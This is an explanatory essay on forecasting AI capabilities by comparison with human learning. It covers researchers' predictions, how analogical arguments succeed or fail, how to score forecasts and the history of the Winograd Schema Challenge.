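# Forecasting AI capabilities by comparison with human learning

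## What it means to forecast AI from human learning

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often rest on comparisons with people. In a human-learning comparison, a forecaster infers what an AI system can do, will do or will need from how a person learns a skill, how much practice it takes or what the person had to know already. Researchers and company executives both rely on these comparisons, and the same fact about people can support very different forecasts.

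Two forecasts from early 2026 start from how little experience people need to learn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, gave one of them at a summit in India in February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice but no car can teach itself to drive that quickly, so the field is still missing something big. When the moderator asked whether machines would become the smartest minds ever known within a lifetime, he said it might happen in the lifetime of some people in the room, but possibly not in his.

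Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged much the same gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Models train on trillions of words and word fragments, he said, and no human ever encounters that many. He called this a genuine puzzle but said it probably does not matter. He predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center", by which he meant large numbers of AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners. He gave roughly even odds of this happening within one to three years, and 90% odds within ten.

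LeCun and Amodei both accept that people learn from less data than machines do. LeCun takes this as a sign that machines lack some mechanism they will need. Amodei thinks enough training can make up for whatever a person inherits or learns early. They are also talking about different abilities, LeCun about cars and household robots and Amodei mostly about work that people do at a computer, so both could turn out to be right.

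Comparisons of this sort have a long and mixed record. LeCun told his audience in India that each new method in seventy years of AI research had brought claims that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that all those claims were wrong. He has used the driving example since at least February 2022, when it appeared in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). A different pattern favours the optimists. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge of the task into their programs, and how more general methods with more computing power overtook those programs each time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named this pattern "the bitter lesson" in 2019.

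### How a language model learns

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "the cat jumped on the", for instance, "table" should get a much higher probability than "of". The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer at each point is the next token.

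Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, without changing the basic method. It appeals to companies because the returns are regular. Loss falls as a power law, roughly *L* = *aC*^*k*, where *C* is the computing power used for training and *k* is a small negative number. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values of *k* between −0.07 and −0.35 across vision, language and audio, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 15% to 55%.

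People have proposed two human counterparts to pretraining. One is childhood, when a person learns how the world works before doing work an employer would pay for. The forum essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that teenagers arrive at their first driving lesson after nearly two decades of something like pretraining. The other is evolution. Amodei points out that a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles, whereas a model starts as random numbers and has to learn that structure too. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning within one lifetime.

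Some researchers don't accept even that. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he sees no real human analogue. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, objects to the comparison with evolution in particular. Willison (2025) quotes him in *AGI is still a decade away* as saying that developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, and that the result is closer to a ghost than to an animal. If Karpathy is right, a model can pick up the end products of human learning, such as legal argument, without passing through the stages that led people to them, which would be enough to make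 the timing of a child's learning a poor guide to a model's.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing a text. This somewhat resembles schooling or the instruction a new employee gets, although the employee can often follow a rule after hearing it once.

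Reinforcement learning comes next and resembles practice. In the usual procedure, as Sutskever describes it, the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that score to adjust the model's tendency to take each of those steps. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt. A teenager learning to drive learns sooner because she can sense immediately that she is driving badly. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player knows during the game that losing a piece was bad. These later stages matter to forecasters because the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial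 training.

In in-context learning, a model adapts to what is in its prompt, such as a manual or a few worked examples, without changing its weights. People compare this to working memory, but a prompt can hold a million tokens, which Amodei estimates would take him days or weeks to read. He therefore places in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. By itself, though, it leaves no change in the model when the session ends. Models still lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job. Patel's example is a video editor who spends six months learning his tastes and those of his audience. Amodei replied that this lack is not among the main complaints he sees about coding models. Patel suggested that software is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought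 this showed that a prompt can be enough, since a model that reads the code takes in at once what a new engineer might need six months to learn.

*The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner has to see in a domain before it can work there competently. That amount depends on the learner's prior, meaning whatever evolution, design or earlier learning has already supplied. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the term is poorly defined until somebody specifies the prior. The same model can seem very inefficient when it trains from random weights and efficient when it picks up a new notation from its prompt. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, agreed that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a car company's data is unfair. But he added that making the comparison fairer does not remove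 the gap, since nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

### Four inferences from people to machines

The simplest way to use human learning in a forecast is to argue that a capability is possible because the brain has it. Sutskever reasons this way about fast learning. He grants that evolution may have prepared people to see and move, which would explain part of how quickly teenagers learn to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and he calls their example "a proof that it can be done", though he cautions that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He expects a machine that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. That range must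 come from his judgement of the research, because the brain's example doesn't imply a date.

LeCun's remark about driving is an example of a second type of argument, the missing-ingredient argument. People need X to do Y, the AI system lacks X, and so it will not do Y until somebody adds X. X is often common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that most adults share and seldom state, such as that a bottle falls when someone lets go of it. Other candidates are embodiment, which is having a body that senses and acts on the physical world, and grounding, which is the connection between words and the things, sensations and actions they refer to. For example, a child who says "hot" has felt heat, while a model trained only on text has only processed the word alongside other words.

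LeCun's X is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets an animal predict the results of its actions. He has a technical reason for thinking that language models will not simply develop one. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a model can score every word in the dictionary because the list is finite, but there is no such list for the next frame of a video, and a system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blur. LeCun's slides for a Harvard talk (LeCun, 2024) state without qualification that language models that generate text one token at a time cannot approach human-level intelligence. The argument works only if nothing can do Y without X, and the fact that people use X to do Y does not show this.

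A missing ingredient is also weak evidence about timing. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard lists six missing ingredients, including continual learning and data efficiency. Bouchard concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that thinks and learns as competently as a human, is very unlikely within five to ten years. Byrnes also believes that current methods lack something fundamental, but he worries that once somebody finds it, powerful AI may need very little hardware.

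That worry rests on a third kind of inference, from a quantity in the brain to a quantity in the machine. Researchers call the brain quantity a biological anchor. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts by estimating how many signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each second. Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second gives 10^13 to 10^15, and Byrnes argues for the lower part of that range. He settles on 10^14 arithmetic operations per second as a very conservative upper bound on what AGI requires, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that a single high-end gaming graphics card can perform. Other forecasters use the number of words a child hears to estimate how many a model should need. Such estimates can suggest that the hardware is sufficient, but they don't predict when anyone will write the program.

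The last inference is about the order in which skills appear. People acquire skills in a rough sequence, and a person who has the late ones nearly always has the early ones. A lawyer who passed the bar exam, for example, can also clear a dinner table. Forecasters who apply this pattern to machines expect them to learn what people find easy first, and assume that a machine that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easy one. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam and write code but cannot clear the table, which is puzzling only if one expects AI to follow the human order. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed long before that tasks people consider intellectually demanding are often easier for computers than getting around in the real world. Such failures are not confined to robots, since heise online also reports the finding that models which excel at complex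 problems can have trouble counting objects.

Sutskever uses an analogy to explain why a model's score on a hard exam may reveal so little about its wider ability. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers can train them on every competition problem ever set and then generate more. A good score is usually a sign of wider ability in people because they don't have time to prepare that much.

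### What a forecast has to state

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies the ability, the test, the date and the type of system before the result is known. If nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, it provides no evidence about the comparison with human learning it was based on.

Forecasts often cause confusion when they are vague about the ability being predicted. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, but that many people had taken it to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He placed several other claims between those two, such as a model doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and each could come true in a different year.

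Even when people agree on a test, they may expect different things from a system that passes it. Three years before that interview, Amodei had forecast systems that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel accepted that the forecast was correct but was dissatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work. The forecast had not mentioned office work. Patel had assumed it because people who can hold such a conversation can usually do office work too.

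Scoring can also make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The chance of credit is *p*^10, so as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from about 0.1% to 35% to 90%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that an apparent jump in the arithmetic ability of OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when researchers gave partial credit. They conclude that the power law for loss is testable, but that the more exciting claim, that scaling brings unpredictable new abilities, is untestable until its supporters say in advance exactly which abilities they expect.

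A date is easier to state, but a forecast also has to specify what will happen by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun says that if current theories hold up, researchers will know in six or seven years whether they are on a good path towards animal-level intelligence, but he does not say what evidence would show this. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the outcome cannot change the score for Amodei's hunch about one to three years. His 90% forecast for ten years will score 0.01 if the event happens by then and 0.81 if it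 does not.

Forecasters most often leave out the type of system, but a forecast about "AI" in general can't test the claim that current models lack a necessary ingredient. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, according to Fortune, but not from models built exactly like today's, and he suggested that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Amodei thinks that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may be enough, though Anthropic is also working on continual learning. A system might arrive in 2029 that does everything an office worker does. The people who said continual learning was indispensable would be wrong if that system were a scaled-up version of current models, but right if it worked only because engineers had found a way for it to keep learning on the job.

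Bouchard rejects much of this quantitative approach. The essay argues that forecasters who rush to put a number on an idea they only half understand end up measuring a crude proxy for it, and that it is better to follow the research on each unsolved problem and judge its progress qualitatively. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin share some of this worry, since they doubt that anyone yet has good tests of cognitive ability in machines. But qualitative judgements vary from person to person, as Bouchard admits. A reader who disagrees about how much progress there has been on generalization, for example, cannot settle the matter until AGI either arrives or fails to arrive.

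## When a comparison supports a prediction

A forecaster can specify the ability, test, date and type of system and still have no good reason to expect the predicted result. If the reason is a comparison with people, the forecaster needs to know when one case is evidence about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of the argument. A source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known ways, and *S* has some further feature *Q*, so *T* plausibly has *Q* too. Here, people are the source and the AI system is the target.

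### What makes an analogy good

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities in a comparison the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, and philosophers still use his terms. Counting the similarities and differences is an unreliable way to judge how strong the argument is, because many similarities are irrelevant. The encyclopedia illustrates this by comparing swans with line segments. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as sameness of length among line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect equal line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

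In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The source and target must share some observable properties. Within the source, those properties must be causally related to the predicted one. And the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. That analogy failed the third condition when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

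These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His reasoning was good, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, proposes two conditions instead. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

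Bartha's approach explains why a closer resemblance can make an argument weaker. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today. Mars today is colder, which makes it more like Antarctica but also makes life less likely.

Even a good analogy may establish little. The encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": having some degree of probability, and deserving investigation. Bartha defends analogies only as a way to show that an idea deserves investigation, which gives little support to anyone who wants to derive a probability or a date from one.

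### Children, physics and text

One argument is that a text model cannot learn common-sense physics, because children learn how objects behave by handling them and a text model handles nothing.

Franklin inferred a shared feature from similarities, while the argument about children uses a difference to predict a missing feature. His inference required only a connection between the properties on his list and the attraction to points. The argument about children, like any missing-ingredient argument, works only if handling is the only way to produce the knowledge.

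Hesse and Bartha would next examine the connection in the source, which is uncertain even there. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this work in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS conference keynote. Many later researchers have argued that infants know this much earlier, but fail to search because they forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements. If so, some knowledge of objects comes before skilled handling. Psychologists still disagree about whether that knowledge is innate.

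The last step is to check whether the connection also holds for the target, here a text model. An infant cannot read, so without touching or watching things she could learn almost nothing about them. A text model has an enormous number of sentences written by adults who have handled things all their lives. This difference is critical in Bartha's sense because it removes the reason for thinking that a learner without hands has nothing to learn from.

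The argument still makes it plausible that a text model will have gaps where people know something but seldom write it down, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. It does not show that the model cannot learn such things. The comparison is also more convincing for catching a ball than for predicting in words where the ball will land.

Claims of this kind have a more general weakness. Nearly every child who has learned physics has handled physical objects, but those children share an ancestry and the same kind of brain and body, so a billion of them are closer to one observation than to a billion as evidence about learners in general. Even a pattern shared by several lineages can mislead. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately and all flap their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping.

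### Four ways a claim of necessity can fail

Suppose that people do need X to do Y. The claim that an AI system needs X too can still fail in four ways.

1. Another route leads to the ability. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess complained that this was not how people played. They were right about people, and the program won anyway.

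2. The data already contain what the ingredient produced. Somebody who has burned a hand writes that stoves are hot, and a model can learn from the sentence without having a hand. Something similar happens in animals. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which is far too soon to have learned running from scratch. Evolution stored the results in the zebra's DNA, so the animal benefits from experience it never had.

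3. The ingredient forms during training, although nobody built it in. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks memorized answers, but they also developed a circuit that works out sums they had not met in training. For a while the memorized answers got in the way, so test scores stayed low even after the general method had formed.

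4. The test never measured the ability. One group of researchers found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

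Millière and Rathkopf's article also describes a case close to the argument about children. In a sentence from a test of common sense, somebody puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. Huginn, an experimental language model, can take more or fewer internal steps before answering. With few steps it favoured "jars", and with more steps it favoured "glow sticks". Anyone who had seen only the quick answer might have concluded that a text model cannot know what fits inside what. One sentence doesn't prove that Huginn understands containers in general, but it does show that the quick answer was weak evidence for that conclusion.

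Bad tests can also make an ability appear where there is none, and people who argue that AI is missing some ingredient can reasonably check for this. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's face, because he failed when he couldn't see it or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell's group found a milder version of this problem in AI models that solve visual puzzles presented as grids of numbers. When the models produced the right grid, the rule they gave was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the size of the numbers, which were supposed to be arbitrary labels for colours.

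### Scoring a missing-ingredient prediction

When a system does Y, people who said it would need X can often claim that somebody must have added X along the way. Sometimes they are right, so a fair scoring rule has to allow for this defense without accepting it every time.

A forecaster who claims that Y needs X should write down in advance what will count as X and what will count as Y. The description of X should refer to things another person can check, such as sensors, types of training data, memory or components of the program. If a system with X passes the test for Y, researchers should train and test an otherwise matching system without X. They can then score the claim that Y needs X separately from the forecast that a particular type of system will not do Y.

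| Result by the stated date | "Y needs X" | "This type of system will not do Y" |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails the test | Survives, with weak support | Correct |
| It passes and lacks X | Refuted | Wrong |
| It passes after developers add X, and a matching system without X fails | Supported | Correct |
| It passes after developers add X, and a matching system without X also passes | Refuted | Wrong |
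| It passes, and X formed during ordinary training | Survives | Wrong |
| It passes, but nobody defined X | No score | Wrong, if the type of system was clear |

Suppose text models keep failing a physics test until 2028, and then a model that also trains on video passes it. The forecast about text models was correct, but the reason given for it, that learning physics requires handling objects, is refuted, because a model that watches videos has not handled anything. The forecaster may now say that learning physics requires some kind of sensory experience. That could well be true, but it is a new prediction, and the success of the old one does not count as evidence for it.

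Vague verbs make predictions hard to check. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell wrote that giving machines common sense will require "imbuing" them with the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causes and other agents. If a network picks up that knowledge from ordinary text, readers could disagree about whether that counts as imbuing.

### How much one failure should count

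Most evidence about an ability is less controlled than a comparison of two matched systems, and often it is a single embarrassing mistake. Bayes' rule shows how much such a mistake should change a forecast. The odds that the performer is weak, given the mistake, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a weak performer makes that mistake as a strong one.

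Suppose, in an invented example, people who are weak at maths fail a certain easy sum 40% of the time and people who are strong at it fail 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 40/2, or 20. An examiner who starts out thinking a person is 50% likely to be weak, which is odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of 20 to 1 after seeing them fail. That is a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

Now suppose that a model fails the same sum, but that models' errors do not follow human difficulty (the share of people who fail a task, or the time a skilled person needs for it). Weak models fail the sum 40% of the time, but strong models also fail it 20% of the time, perhaps because of how they process digits. The ratio is only 2, so the odds that the model is weak move from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability becomes 67%.

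The starting probability also matters. If the model has already solved many hard problems, an examiner might begin with a 10% probability that it is weak. The same failure then raises this to 18% if the ratio is 2, and to 69% if the ratio is 20. Further failures add much evidence only if they have different causes. Five independent failures, each with a ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 32, but five sums that go wrong for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

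The same discount applies to a model's successes. Suppose passing the bar exam is 20 times as common among able lawyers as among poor ones, but only twice as common among able models as among poor ones, because even poor models have read many old exams. If we start with a 50% chance that each is able, a pass raises it to 95% for the person and 67% for the model. A forecaster who discounts a model's silly mistakes but not its exam results is judging the mistakes by the model's ratio and the results by the human one.

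In these examples, the comparison with people supplies the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an analogy usually contains no new evidence, since everybody already knew the similarities, so Bayesians have trouble seeing how it could raise a probability. Some let it influence the starting probability instead. Using a human ratio for a machine is harder to defend, because researchers can measure the machine's own ratio by testing many models.

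### Warnings about human comparisons

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known warning against using people as a template for AI. Sutton says that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that progress then levels off. In chess, and twenty years later in Go, general methods that used more computation overtook programs built on human knowledge of the game. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks that learn their own.

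Sutton chose these four fields himself, and each had a fairly clear measure of success. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from the computer-vision conference CVPR, which found "a strong adherence" to his principles. This is useful support, although vision was already one of his examples. His lesson is also narrower than people sometimes assume, because he objects to building in the contents of human minds, such as our ideas about space and objects, but not to methods of learning that people and animals also use. He wants machines that can make discoveries as people do.

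Sutton doubts that language models follow his lesson. According to Karpathy, who was responding to an interview with him, Sutton objects to their dependence on human-written text, which is limited in quantity and carries human biases. Sutton would prefer a machine that learns by interacting with the world, and remarked that "If we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done." So one of the strongest critics of imitating human thought uses a comparison with animals to explain what is missing.

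Karpathy thinks the squirrel is a doubtful guide, because evolution had produced most of its abilities before it was born. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use internet text to get a network to a reasonable starting point. He calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution", and suggests that the resulting networks, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals what planes are to birds. The analogy is a good reminder that another route may exist, but it is less useful for predicting what that route will produce. Nobody could have worked out from the fact that planes don't flap their wings that they would be able to cross an ocean but not land on a branch. Karpathy also allows that further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or that the two might diverge further.

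Karpathy also makes missing-ingredient arguments. Willison quotes him in October 2025 saying that AI agents could not yet replace an employee because they lacked continual learning, among other things, and that fixing all this would take about a decade. When Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying partly on intuition and partly on about 15 years of watching how predictions turned out. His estimate, like Sutskever's, did not come from the comparison with people.

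Mitchell identifies four fallacies to explain why people have so often been too optimistic about AI. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. In 2016, for instance, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a person can do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell thinks Ng greatly underestimated how much unconscious work such tasks involve.

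The third fallacy is to assume that a program or test is accurately named. Calling a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" does not show that it understands anything, and a model that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned shortcuts that work only on that test. The fourth is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when research on people suggests that thinking also depends on the body and the emotions.

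The warnings about names and easy tasks hold up well for both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The warning about narrow tasks applies to pessimists too, since failure at a narrow task is as weak a guide to general intelligence as success at one. The claim about bodies is weaker because Mitchell's evidence for it comes from humans. It may be correct about them, but whether a machine needs a body would still be an open question, for the same reasons as in the argument about physics. Some of her examples are also out of date. In 2021 she counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and models now do it well.

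Mitchell's later proposal is more cautious. She recommends studying AI models with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which also cannot be assumed to think like human adults. Researchers would run control experiments, change the test items, examine the errors and investigate how the system gets its answers, without assuming that the results will match those from humans or animals.

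Millière and Rathkopf worry about bias in the other direction, anthropocentric bias, which means holding machines to human standards without good reason. They describe two forms. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. They argue that a network that gets sums right by an unfamiliar method can still add, unlike one that only looks up memorized sums.

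A dispute about analogies shows how hard this can be to apply. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did well on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Mitchell and Martha Lewis shuffled the alphabet, GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. The lower scores could mean that the models lacked the ability to reason by analogy, or that poor counting hid it.

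An excuse like this should count only if it identifies a change that should restore the ability, and the change works, as it did when Lampinen added examples to the prompt. Otherwise it could excuse any failure. The failure still matters to a customer whose job involves counting, whichever explanation is right.

### The case for comparing anyway

None of these critics wants to abandon comparisons altogether. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), records Mitchell's view that analogy is central to intelligence, even though it leads people to overestimate machines. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human abilities, provided researchers use them as a guide to what to look for and not as a list of requirements.

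Comparisons also make a forecaster's assumptions easier to criticize than the usual alternatives do. A forecaster who extends a line on a graph assumes that the future will resemble the past, and may never say why. One who says that a model is like a child without hands has stated an assumption that critics can examine. This helps only if someone tests the assumption. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity by calling for an experiment. Some nineteenth-century physicists were misled by the idea that atoms vibrate like tuning forks. They spent years looking for musical patterns in the light that atoms emit, until quantum mechanics supplied a completely different explanation.

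The claim about children and physics could lead to an experiment too. Researchers could train two models on the same text, give one additional data from a robot that picks things up and drops them, and ask both about physical situations that nobody has written about. If the model with the robot data did clearly better, handling objects would have added something that the text lacked. If both did equally well, defenders of the claim would have to look for the effects of handling in abilities that written questions cannot test, such as gripping a wet glass.

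## Past predictions about common sense and bodily experience

The belief that a machine needs a body to understand everyday life is much older than language models. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and later at Berkeley, applied it to computers in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers at the time were writing down facts and rules for their programs to follow. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus replied that most of what adults know about ordinary things is skill, and that nobody could write all of it down. He later argued that to understand what a chair is for, a program would have to know how people sit, when they get tired and which way their knees bend, and that each of these facts depends on others.

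Dreyfus thought machines lacked a living body with needs and habits. He judged them by their everyday understanding, but didn't specify what level would count as success or give a date. He was largely right about the programs he criticized. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, but decades of work didn't produce a machine with the common sense of an ordinary adult. LeCun dismissed the hand-written approach as hopeless in *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

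The argument became riskier when Dreyfus applied it to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought a network could generalize from its own experience as people do only if it had human needs and emotions, and a body that could move and get hurt like ours. They allowed that trainers could instead teach a network which associations to make. That exception turned out to cover a great deal, because language models learn from text written by people with bodies. A model that answers sensibly about chairs therefore does not refute the brothers' claim about learning from one's own experience, but anyone who had used that claim to predict which questions a network could answer would have been badly wrong.

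### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified common sense as what AI lacked. In 2010 he proposed a test that seemed to require common sense and that a computer could mark. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the example its questions are modelled on. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it.

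The best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to identify what is too large, the trophy or the suitcase. If the last word changes to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The testers pick one of the two versions at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets one version right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%. People seem to answer by using their knowledge that a thing doesn't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

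Levesque also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. For example, he would not allow a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Good schemas were hard to write. Davis produced most of the collection in the summer of 2010 at about three an hour, and the standard test has only 273 sentences.

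For years, programs did little better than guessing. Most of the scores below come from the history by Kocijan and colleagues. The 2018 score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the last one from OpenAI's own 2020 paper on GPT-3.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entrants in the only contest, on 60 similar pronoun questions | 58% |
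| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original questions | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Pretrained language model with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Larger pretrained model with extra training on such questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training for the task | 88–90% |
| | People | about 95% |

Most of the 2016 entrants gave their programs the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs failed on new ones. The systems that succeeded in 2019 were trained on a great deal of ordinary text and then on questions of the same kind. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% using about 44,000 such questions collected from online workers. GPT-3 did nearly as well through scaling alone. None of these systems had a body or was trained on pictures, and none was given rules about containers.

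Levesque and his colleagues expected that a program could not do well on the test without common sense. That prediction is hard to score by the rule in the previous section, because they had no other way to check for common sense. Kocijan and colleagues think the expectation was a mistake. They warn against assuming that a machine must do a task the same way people do, and conclude that a system can work out what a pronoun refers to without being able to reason about everyday life in general.

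The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, a sceptic, predicted this in February 2011. He wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers, who would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. His forecast was better than Levesque's because he foresaw that programs would pass the test and roughly how they would do it, whereas most people who thought AI lacked common sense expected programs to keep failing.

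Other critics doubted the scores themselves. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the marking was too lax, that the sentences still contained accidental clues and that relevant knowledge had leaked in from the training data. The marking gave credit for single sentences rather than for pairs. A program that guesses gets 50% of single sentences right but only 25% of pairs, and one that gets 90% of sentences right may have solved as few as 80% of the pairs. When Elazar's group corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

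The accidental clues seem to have mattered less. Another group found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be answered by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", a word people use far more often about roofs than about trees. Even if the 90.1% system got all 37 right by association alone, it still answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

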